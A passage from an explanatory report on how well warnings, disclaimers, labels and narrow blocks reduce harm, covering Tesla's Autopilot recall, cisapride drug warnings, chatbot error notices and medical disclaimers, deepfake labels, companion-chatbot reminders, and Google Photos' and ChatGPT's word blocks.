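Later changes to the software complicate the comparison further. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the closer driver monitoring that begins after Autopilot is engaged. A company can revise a software remedy at any time, so the regulator has to establish which version it is judging. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left the updates out of it. If crashes on wet roads fell, the cause might be the skidding update rather than the recall remedy.

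Because crash counts could show so little, much of the NHTSA letter concerns how Tesla had designed the remedy. For each of the remedy's five parts, the agency asked what evidence supported it, whether Tesla had tested it with human participants, and whether Tesla had calculated the percentage of relevant crashes it should prevent. The FAA had relied on a comparable figure for the 737 MAX, the share of crews who would respond in time, without measuring it. Koopman told Krisher that he found it hard to believe that much analysis showed Tesla's changes would improve safety.

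Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, had a more basic objection. Her research suggests that once a car takes over the steering, drivers have little left to think about and can face the road with their minds elsewhere. If she is right, better monitoring can reduce the risk only so far, and reducing it further would require limiting where Autopilot works or changing how much of the driving it does.

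NHTSA is using the same procedure on a newer product, Waymo's driverless cars. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into the cars, which had been passing stopped school buses. Waymo had reported that every affected car had the corrective software by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after that date. Missed updates cannot explain those incidents, and neither can inattentive drivers, because the cars have no drivers.

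### Where the Autopilot query stands

Tesla had to start answering NHTSA's information request by 1 July 2024 or face penalties of up to $27,168 per violation per day. It sent a first response that day but asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential, and the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) states that no public version exists. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tesla tested the remedy on drivers or what effect it predicted.

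RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list built on the agency's data, still showed the query as open in April 2026, and NHTSA had not announced its closing by early December. According to NHTSA, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99 per cent, had the update by the end of 2025. That is an excellent completion rate, but its value depends on whether the update works, and NHTSA has not said whether it does more than two and a half years after opening the query. Safety experts told Krisher that the agency could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot operates, or even force it to disable Autopilot until the system is fixed.

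### The braking probe that NHTSA closed

Another Tesla investigation ended more easily. In February 2022 NHTSA opened a probe into "phantom braking", in which a car using cruise control or Autopilot slows suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars under investigation, and the probe later grew to cover 695,000. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver then pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

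Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the probe on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Reuters reported the closure on 2 July in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives evidence beyond the fall in reports. The agency and Tesla had received reports about some 25,900 cars, and NHTSA identified no collision in any of them. The cars stayed in their lanes and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a crash. NHTSA concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the probe was not a finding that no defect existed.

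The low hazard probably mattered more than the updates. Complaints had risen around the time of a related recall, the opening of the probe and press coverage, so part of the later fall may reflect fading publicity. NHTSA did not publish a comparison that would separate the effect of the updates from that of fading publicity, and it had less need of one because there were no collisions to explain.

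The agency took a similar view of a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes involving this feature, compared with the 20 that helped to open the Autopilot query. But those 100 were mostly low-speed bumps and nobody was hurt, and the agency closed the probe in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The frontal crashes in the Autopilot investigation had killed 14 people before the recall, so even a few more of them were a much greater concern.

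Complaints are also much better evidence of unexpected braking than of inattention. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow notices at once and may well report it, but a driver whose attention has drifted usually doesn't notice unless there is a crash. Tesla's records contained 25,731 reports of unexpected braking, but when it filed the Autopilot recall, it could identify only nine warranty claims that might be related to the defect. Warranty claims are a narrower category than reports, but the difference is still very large. Even if there had been no complaints about Autopilot, that would be little evidence that drivers were watching the road.

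## Warnings to doctors and to chatbot users

Pilots fighting MCAS and drivers using Autopilot had seconds to respond to a warning. Doctors and chatbot users usually have longer and can often look something up before they act, so warnings ought to work better for them. The evidence on these two groups is also better, because prescription records show whether doctors changed what they prescribed, and several experiments have compared chatbot users who saw a warning with others who did not.

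### How the losses multiply

A warning prevents harm only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a similar sequence from earlier research on warnings, in which people notice a warning, comprehend it and respond to it. Only people who complete one step can complete the next, so the share who act on a warning is the product of the shares who complete each step among those who reach it.

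Suppose that 70 per cent of users notice a warning, 90 per cent of those understand it, 70 per cent of those believe it, and half of those act on it. Then only about 22 users in 100 act on the warning (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22), even though no single step loses more than half of the users who reach it. A bigger banner that everybody notices would raise the result only to about 32 in 100, because some users would still not understand the warning, believe it or act on it.

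Even the figure of 22 may overstate the warning's effect, since some of those people would have been careful anyway. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare people who saw the warning with people who didn't, or at least with the period before it appeared. The last step, following the warning, also takes more than willingness. For example, a doctor can't follow a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs without knowing that the patient takes the other drug.

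### Cisapride: five label changes and a withdrawal

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, speeds up the movement of food through the gut. Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced it in the United States in 1993 as Propulsid. The drug lengthens the QT interval, a part of each heartbeat that doctors measure with an electrocardiogram (ECG), and in some patients this causes a heart rhythm that can kill.

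The danger of cisapride depended heavily on the patient's other medicines and illnesses. Some medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin, interfere with how the body breaks cisapride down. Others lengthen the QT interval themselves, and heart disease or an electrolyte disorder adds to the risk. Early evidence had been reassuring. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on this class of drugs, reported that data on more than 23,000 patients suggested cisapride was remarkably safe. A study of almost 37,000 patients found no clear excess of serious rhythm disorders, but its margin of error was wide enough to include anything from a fifth to nearly ten times the normal risk.

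A warning was therefore a reasonable first response. If doctors could identify the patients at risk, they could withhold the drug from them and keep prescribing it to everyone else. The label changed five times between 1993 and early 2000, and letters to doctors accompanied the changes in February 1995, October 1995 and June 1998. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the drug contraindicated in patients who took the risky medicines or had the risky illnesses, meaning that doctors should not prescribe it to them. The FDA added this contraindication to the boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label.

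Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, measured the effect of the June 1998 action. They used records from two managed care organisations and one state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The records covered 24,840 cisapride users in the year before the action and 22,459 in the year after. The researchers counted the users who, according to the label, should not have taken the drug because of another medicine or an illness.

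| Site | Contraindicated users, year before | Contraindicated users, year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

The reductions were also minor among new users. Doctors may hesitate to stop a drug that seems to suit a patient, but that hesitation does not explain why they would start a new patient on it. Smalley and colleagues concluded that the action had "no material effect" on contraindicated use.

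Guo, Curkendall and colleagues (2003) did find an effect from the same warning in *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications*. They followed 38,757 patients from July 1993 to December 1998 and counted how often a supply of cisapride overlapped with a supply of a drug contraindicated on its label. They used an interrupted time series to estimate the trend before each label change and test whether the level shifted afterwards. The overlapping share fell by about one percentage point after June 1998 and stayed lower. Neither of the 1995 label changes had a significant effect.

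An earlier analysis of the same data, *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000), had one author from Janssen. It put the June 1998 reduction at 30 per cent in relative terms and also attributed a 15 per cent reduction to the October 1995 letter. The 15 per cent result did not hold up under the later method, so it deserves little weight.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Guo and colleagues counted only pairs of drugs. A forbidden pair was involved in 3.6 per cent of cisapride dispensings, so a drop of one percentage point was a large relative improvement. Smalley and colleagues counted users instead of dispensings, and included illnesses as well as drug pairs. Their starting figures were 26 to 60 per cent, so a drop of two points left more than nine-tenths of the problem in place. The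 warning probably prevented a good share of the forbidden pairs, but these were a small part of the dangerous prescribing.

Forbidden pairs are also easier to avoid. A doctor can often choose a different antibiotic for a week, whereas a patient with heart disease has to give up cisapride altogether. A pharmacist can also see a pair without knowing the patient's medical history. In the 2000 analysis, the same pharmacy dispensed both drugs in 97 per cent of the overlaps, but the same doctor had prescribed both in only 51 per cent. In the rest, a doctor could have read and believed the letter without knowing about the second prescription. A pharmacy computer that blocked the second drug, which would be a guard in the order of priority, could have caught nearly all of these pairs.

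By the end of 1999, the FDA had received 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms in people taking cisapride, including 80 deaths, according to Pink Sheet's *Propulsid Limited Access Program Allows Off-Label Use To Continue* (2000). In January 2000 the agency issued one more warning, telling doctors to try other treatments first and not to prescribe cisapride without an ECG (Gottlieb, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*, 2000).

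Two months later Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop marketing the drug in the United States on 14 July. About 350,000 Americans were taking it. If the rates that Smalley and colleagues found after the 1998 warning still applied to all of them, between 84,000 and 203,000 were taking it against the label's advice. The decision also spared the company a public FDA committee meeting in April, where withdrawal would have been one of the options.

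Cisapride remained available through a limited-access programme. Janssen said doctors would have to document that the patient had tried other treatments, had had an ECG and was not taking a contraindicated drug. These conditions closely resemble the advice on the label, which doctors could overlook and still prescribe the drug. Under the programme, they could not get it without the documents.

Doctors respond to some warnings. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that use of the drug fell after the FDA gave it a boxed warning. The warning coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the fall. In *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, researchers report that Medicaid use of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, dropped 38 per cent after FDA safety communications.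 They suspect the drop may have harmed public health.

Doctors could respond to both of those warnings simply by prescribing less of the drug. To follow the cisapride warning, they had to separate the patients who could safely take the drug from those who could not, which is harder and requires information they may not have. Chatbot users face a similar problem, because most answers are fine and they have to pick out the wrong ones.

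### The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

ChatGPT's standing notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show users which ones are wrong. It can make users trust every answer less or prompt them to check, but only checking helps them tell good answers from bad ones.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) separates these two effects by dividing the share of people who follow good advice by the share who follow bad advice. Suppose that 60 per cent follow good advice and 40 per cent follow bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers these shares to 45 and 30 per cent, it has cut both useful reliance and over-reliance by a quarter, and the ratio is still 1.5. A warning has to raise the ratio to make people better at telling good advice from bad.

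They tested this on 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was wrong about as often as it was right, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The reminder significantly raised the ratio on the logic questions, but not on the jar estimates. Neither of two more elaborate interventions significantly raised it on the logic questions. On both tasks, the accuracy of the reminder group's final answers did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no reminder.

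*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) reports a more favourable result, from a test in which people answered questions with the help of an AI system. When the system's output contained a few errors, 81 per cent of answers were correct with a standard warning and 64 per cent without one. With many errors, the figures were 69 and 56 per cent. With no errors, the warned group did slightly worse, at 97 per cent against 100.

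Two larger tests of the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning notice detected no effect. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After the students chose one, they read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it. The students were already giving the advice unusually little weight, so the notice had little over-reliance to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough to hide a substantial effect in either direction.

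Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had people read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics. A notice placed after the article changed neither readers' trust in AI nor how far they relied on the article's claims. A longer passage about why AI makes errors lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the specific claims did reduce that influence.

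A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that people could check some answers on the spot but not others. Someone with a logic question can reread the whole argument, but nobody can count the hidden beans in a photograph, and the medical cases had no single right answer. The experiments did not deliberately vary how easily answers could be checked, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits a wider review of the research.

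In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three things that many studies conflate: whether users doubt an answer, verify it, or rely on it. In the studies they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source citations worked better, apparently because they make answers easier to check. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped users catch errors. Explanations, however, could make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

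The experiments probably overstate the effect of a standing notice, because participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw their reminder at most four times, while a regular user sees the same line every day. People stop noticing warnings that rarely turn out to matter, which lowers the first share in the multiplication. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the effect of a fixed disclaimer may not last.

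Asking users whether a notice influenced them isn't enough to establish whether it did. In Todkar's small survey of 52 people, respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 out of 5 when it appeared in a banner above the text, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A model can also include a warning in the answer itself, tailored to the question. Early chatbots often did this with medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put each of 500 patient questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent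 for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline also appears among OpenAI's models alone. GPT-4 included a disclaimer in 16.5 per cent of answers, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7 per cent, and GPT-4.5 in none. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, to an average of 1.05 per cent in 2025. The figures for text are more dependable, because the image average is hard to reconcile with their result for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attached disclaimers to between 26 and 69 per cent of images, depending on the type.

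Even in 2022, disclaimers were rare where the physical danger was greatest. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions, such as whether two medicines were safe to take together.

These figures leave out some warnings that users see. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through the interface for software developers rather than the consumer apps, which can display a standing notice. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the model isn't one. The decline is not uniform either. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found frequent medical disclaimers when researchers asked chatbots for homeopathic remedies, but the disclaimers varied between chatbots and dates, apparently because the companies kept adjusting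 their systems.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, suggested in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that removing them might be a way to win users' trust and increase use. Or developers may have considered them less necessary as the models improved. For images, Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurate models did include fewer disclaimers.

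The fall in disclaimers from 26 per cent to 1 per cent probably reduced safety less than its size suggests, because disclaimers have such uncertain effects. In *But it sounded confident*, people judged chatbot advice about various symptoms. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered their trust, but the effect of disclaimers on their willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting disclaimers makes sense, but putting one in every answer would recreate the conditions in which people stop reading them.

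### Labels on videos and images made with AI

Warning people about a fake video seems easier, because a label can identify the specific item they should disregard. The European Union's AI Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) to disclose that the content is artificial.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether viewers disregard a deepfake video after reading a warning. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before the video, some viewers read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of viewers who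 believed the accusation and cited the video as a reason.

| What viewers saw | Bribe (second experiment) | Eating meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

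In the bribery case, the deepfake raised belief in the official's guilt by about 76 percentage points compared with the version without an audible confession. The specific warning removed about 39 of those points, a much stronger effect than any chatbot notice has shown, but about half of the deepfake's influence remained.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 viewers who read the specific warning (69 per cent) said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. But 28 of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. Only 24 of the 75 (32 per cent) both recognised the deepfake and disregarded it.

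The steps do not always follow in order, though. In the second experiment, the general warning did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their belief in the official's guilt. It probably made them more cautious without changing their view of this video. It had a similar but smaller effect on viewers of the real video, who had no reason to doubt it.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a serious alternative explanation. The official was fictional, so viewers had no facts about him outside the story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot and answered accordingly. People might well discount a fake video of a real politician more thoroughly.

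A larger study with a different set-up did not remove this doubt. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false considerably reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers were still more likely to think the politician guilty than people who had read only the briefing.

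Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels on images in social media posts and found that participants relied on the labels to judge whether claims were true. They became more likely to believe false posts with human-made images, which had no label. An AI label describes how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true, so a real photograph with a false caption gets no warning.

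### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have also turned to warnings for people who talk to chatbots for company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The operator must display a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

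The duty to adults is narrower than in an earlier draft. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that draft required a notice for all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours afterwards. The difference may be small in practice, because a cautious company may show the notice to everybody. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Injured users can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

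The notice would help someone who thought a person was typing, but most users of companion chatbots already know that no one is, so it gives them no new information. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew to be artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' accounts of overreliance on companion chatbots, cites earlier research with the same finding about attachment.

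The best experiment on such a notice found no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a permanent banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." There was no statistically significant difference between this group and people who saw no banner in their trust in the chatbot, their belief that they had been in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

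Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships. Both lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how much they wanted to make amends, although effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations remain possible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, but that the chatbot's influence may come from users' feeling of being understood, which no banner reduced. The experiment covered a single short conversation, so it did not test whether reminders prevent attachment over months.

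UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology. They argue that such reminders could do harm, citing evidence that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder might encourage the closeness it is meant to prevent. For someone who feels supported only by a chatbot, a reminder that it isn't human could also deepen their loneliness. They worry most that some users may wish to leave this world to join the chatbot, and cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed this wish.

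The argument that reminders are useless to people who already know they are talking to an AI is well supported. The argument that reminders cause harm is much less certain. It rests on plausible mechanisms and individual cases, and no trial has compared distressed users who got reminders with those who did not. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to show reminders and when to hold them back, such as during an emotionally intense conversation, rather than for abolishing them. A fixed three-hour timer shows reminders regardless of how the conversation is going.

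In addition to reminders, SB 243 requires a safeguard that does not depend on the user noticing a banner. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line.

### What a disclaimer did for OpenAI in court

A notice that barely changes what users do can still protect the company that displays it. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for the company without a trial.

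The disclaimers mattered because a statement is defamatory only if a reader could take it as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason noted ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes provides inaccurate information. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

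The ruling is weaker support for disclaimers than it may seem. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that the judge gave three independent reasons for the decision, so it did not depend on the warnings alone. Riehl was also a journalist working from an actual complaint, so his disbelief does not show that the notice worked. A less careful user might have repeated the accusation, and Walters, whom it would have hurt, never saw any warning.

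Companies also cannot count on the same result when a customer does believe the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues contrast such protection with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site.

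## Google Photos and ChatGPT: blocking a word instead of correcting the model

A warning leaves a bad output on the screen and relies on the user to discount it, whereas blocking a word prevents the output from appearing. Google did this in 2015, after its photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. OpenAI blocked several people's names, including those of at least two people about whom ChatGPT had invented accusations. Both blocks stopped the outputs people had complained about, but they also stopped harmless ones and left the underlying models uncorrected.

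### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

Google Photos, launched in May 2015, recognises what is in pictures so that users can search for "dog" or "beach". That June the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a long-standing racist insult. Google apologised and promised longer-term fixes. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015) reports that, as a temporary first step, Google removed the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas.

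The block was still there two and a half years later. For Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked, as did searches for capuchin monkeys that left out the word "monkey".

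The block had apparently grown by the time reporters tried 44 images for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). Baboons and orangutans were now missing as well, though lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans, still appeared. Apple's photo app had much the same gap, and Apple declined to explain it. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

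The argument for blocking the word is reasonable, and the size of the service makes it stronger. On the app's tenth birthday, Google reported that Photos held more than 9 trillion photos and videos and that over 370 million people searched their photos each month. If one in a thousand of those people looks for a monkey or an ape once a month, the block interferes with about 370,000 searches a month, mostly as a minor nuisance. But a model that made the offensive mistake on only one item in a billion would make it about 9,000 times. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while".

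The block covers only one set of labels in one product, but the problem came from how Google had built the model. Two former employees said the training images had included too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. A model with that fault can make other mistakes about the same people. Years later, in internal tests, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company had to fix it before release.

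Google Vision, a separate image-labelling service, had a similar problem. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, by the journalist Kayser-Bril, describes a test of the service on two versions of the same cartoon characters. It labelled the darker-skinned version "Mammals" but not the lighter one, and with most other characters a dark overlay on the skin produced an animal label. Google called the result unacceptable. In an earlier case, the service had labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it and a "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. Google responded by showing the "gun" label only when the software was highly certain. This measure, too, controlled the label. These examples don't show that the Photos model still has the fault. Cartoons are unusual inputs, and Kayser-Bril acknowledges that nobody can identify the precise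 causes without an independent audit.

Google told the Times that it had diversified its image collections, so it may have largely fixed the underlying Photos model. When the reporters gave Google's visual search tool, Google Lens, a picture of a gorilla, the tool didn't name the animal but showed pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise one. But while the label is blocked, outsiders can't check whether Photos would still apply it to people.

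Nobody seems to have run a comparable test since 2023, but Google still blocks words in the app. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) found that the app refused searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana", even where the drug is legal and even in the older keyword search. Such a rule makes some sense for a chatbot that might give advice about drugs, but in Google Photos it stops people from finding pictures they took themselves.

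### The names that ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop when it reached the name and show an error. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

OpenAI did not explain the whole list, but two names have a likely explanation. In 2023 Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, wrote that year that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article as evidence. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. ChatGPT could soon write that name again, but the other names stayed blocked longer.

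Developers who used OpenAI's models without going through ChatGPT could still get answers containing the names. The block was therefore part of the product around the model, and whatever had led the model to invent accusations was still there.

For someone in Hood's position, a block is still much better than nothing, because it immediately stops ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. But it also stops ChatGPT from saying anything true about him, including that he was the whistleblower, and it affects everyone who shares his name.

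### Is hiding a falsehood the same as correcting it?

The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, says that blocking false output is not enough. In March 2025 it filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. It also got some details right, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

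The complaint relies on the accuracy rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which Norway also applies. Under this rule, personal data must be accurate, and whoever processes it must take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. According to noyb, OpenAI cannot meet this duty by warning users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, or by hiding a falsehood from them while still processing it internally. In the complaint, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it.

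OpenAI replied that the new complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT. It said it had since added web search, which improves accuracy, and was still working to reduce invented answers. ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer by then, as noyb acknowledged, but the group argued that the false information might remain in the model.

Web search is a better remedy than blocking a name because it can replace a false answer with a true one. But it is still an add-on, and it works only if ChatGPT searches and finds something reliable. That is less likely for a private person, because there may be little about them online.

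The weaker part of noyb's argument is the idea that the model stores the falsehood. A language model is not a database with an entry for each person. ChatGPT mixed correct details with an invented crime, which suggests that it made up the story as it wrote, so there may be no false record to delete. This doesn't help OpenAI much, because if the model can make up such a story once, it can do so again. The original question now gets a harmless answer, but that is weak evidence that the model won't.

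Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) make a stricter version of this argument about copyright in *Position*. They assume for the sake of argument that a filter works perfectly, so that a model's outputs are identical to those of a model that never saw the copyrighted works. They argue that the developer is still liable, because the infringement was already complete when it copied the works for training. Their premise that unlicensed training infringes copyright is contested. The duty of accuracy is also different, because it concerns the data as they are now. A real correction could therefore satisfy noyb, whereas no later change to the model could undo the copying.

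### The two errors of a narrow fix

A narrow fix can miss close variants of the problem, as when Google removed a label in one product and a similar fault appeared in another. It can also block harmless uses, such as a search for photos from the zoo.

Reducing one of the two errors usually increases the other. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses a man called Peter Hall of fraud in 1,000 answers a month. Of these, 700 give his full name, while 300 call him "the former treasurer" or misspell the name. Another 20,000 answers a month contain the name but are harmless, because they are about other people called Peter Hall or say something true about him. The developer could block every answer that contains the name, or only those that contain both the name and the word "fraud".

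| Rule | False accusations stopped | False accusations missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block "Peter Hall" | 700 | 300 | 20,000 |
| Block "Peter Hall" with "fraud" | 500 | 500 | 400 |

The first rule has a miss rate of 30 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of the answers it blocks are false accusations. The second blocks far fewer harmless answers, but its miss rate is 50 per cent because it also lets through answers that say "embezzled" or "stole". Neither rule can check whether a statement about Hall is true. Both rules might still pass if a developer tests only the prompt in the complaint, and the developer would then not see these problems.

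The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes this pattern in *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* (RLHF is training on human feedback). According to the post, AI companies often fixed a bias within hours of GDELT reporting it, but changing a few words in the prompt brought it back. Later model updates sometimes undid whole groups of fixes. The post gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common this is. GDELT also points out that narrow fixes can mislead users, who may try a published example, get a good answer and conclude that the original was a fluke.

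### A learned prefix instead of a blocked word

Blocking a word fails partly because the filter matches spelling rather than meaning. A fix that works through the model can use what the model has learned about language, so it is more likely to cover paraphrases. Researchers have tried to get this benefit without retraining the whole model.

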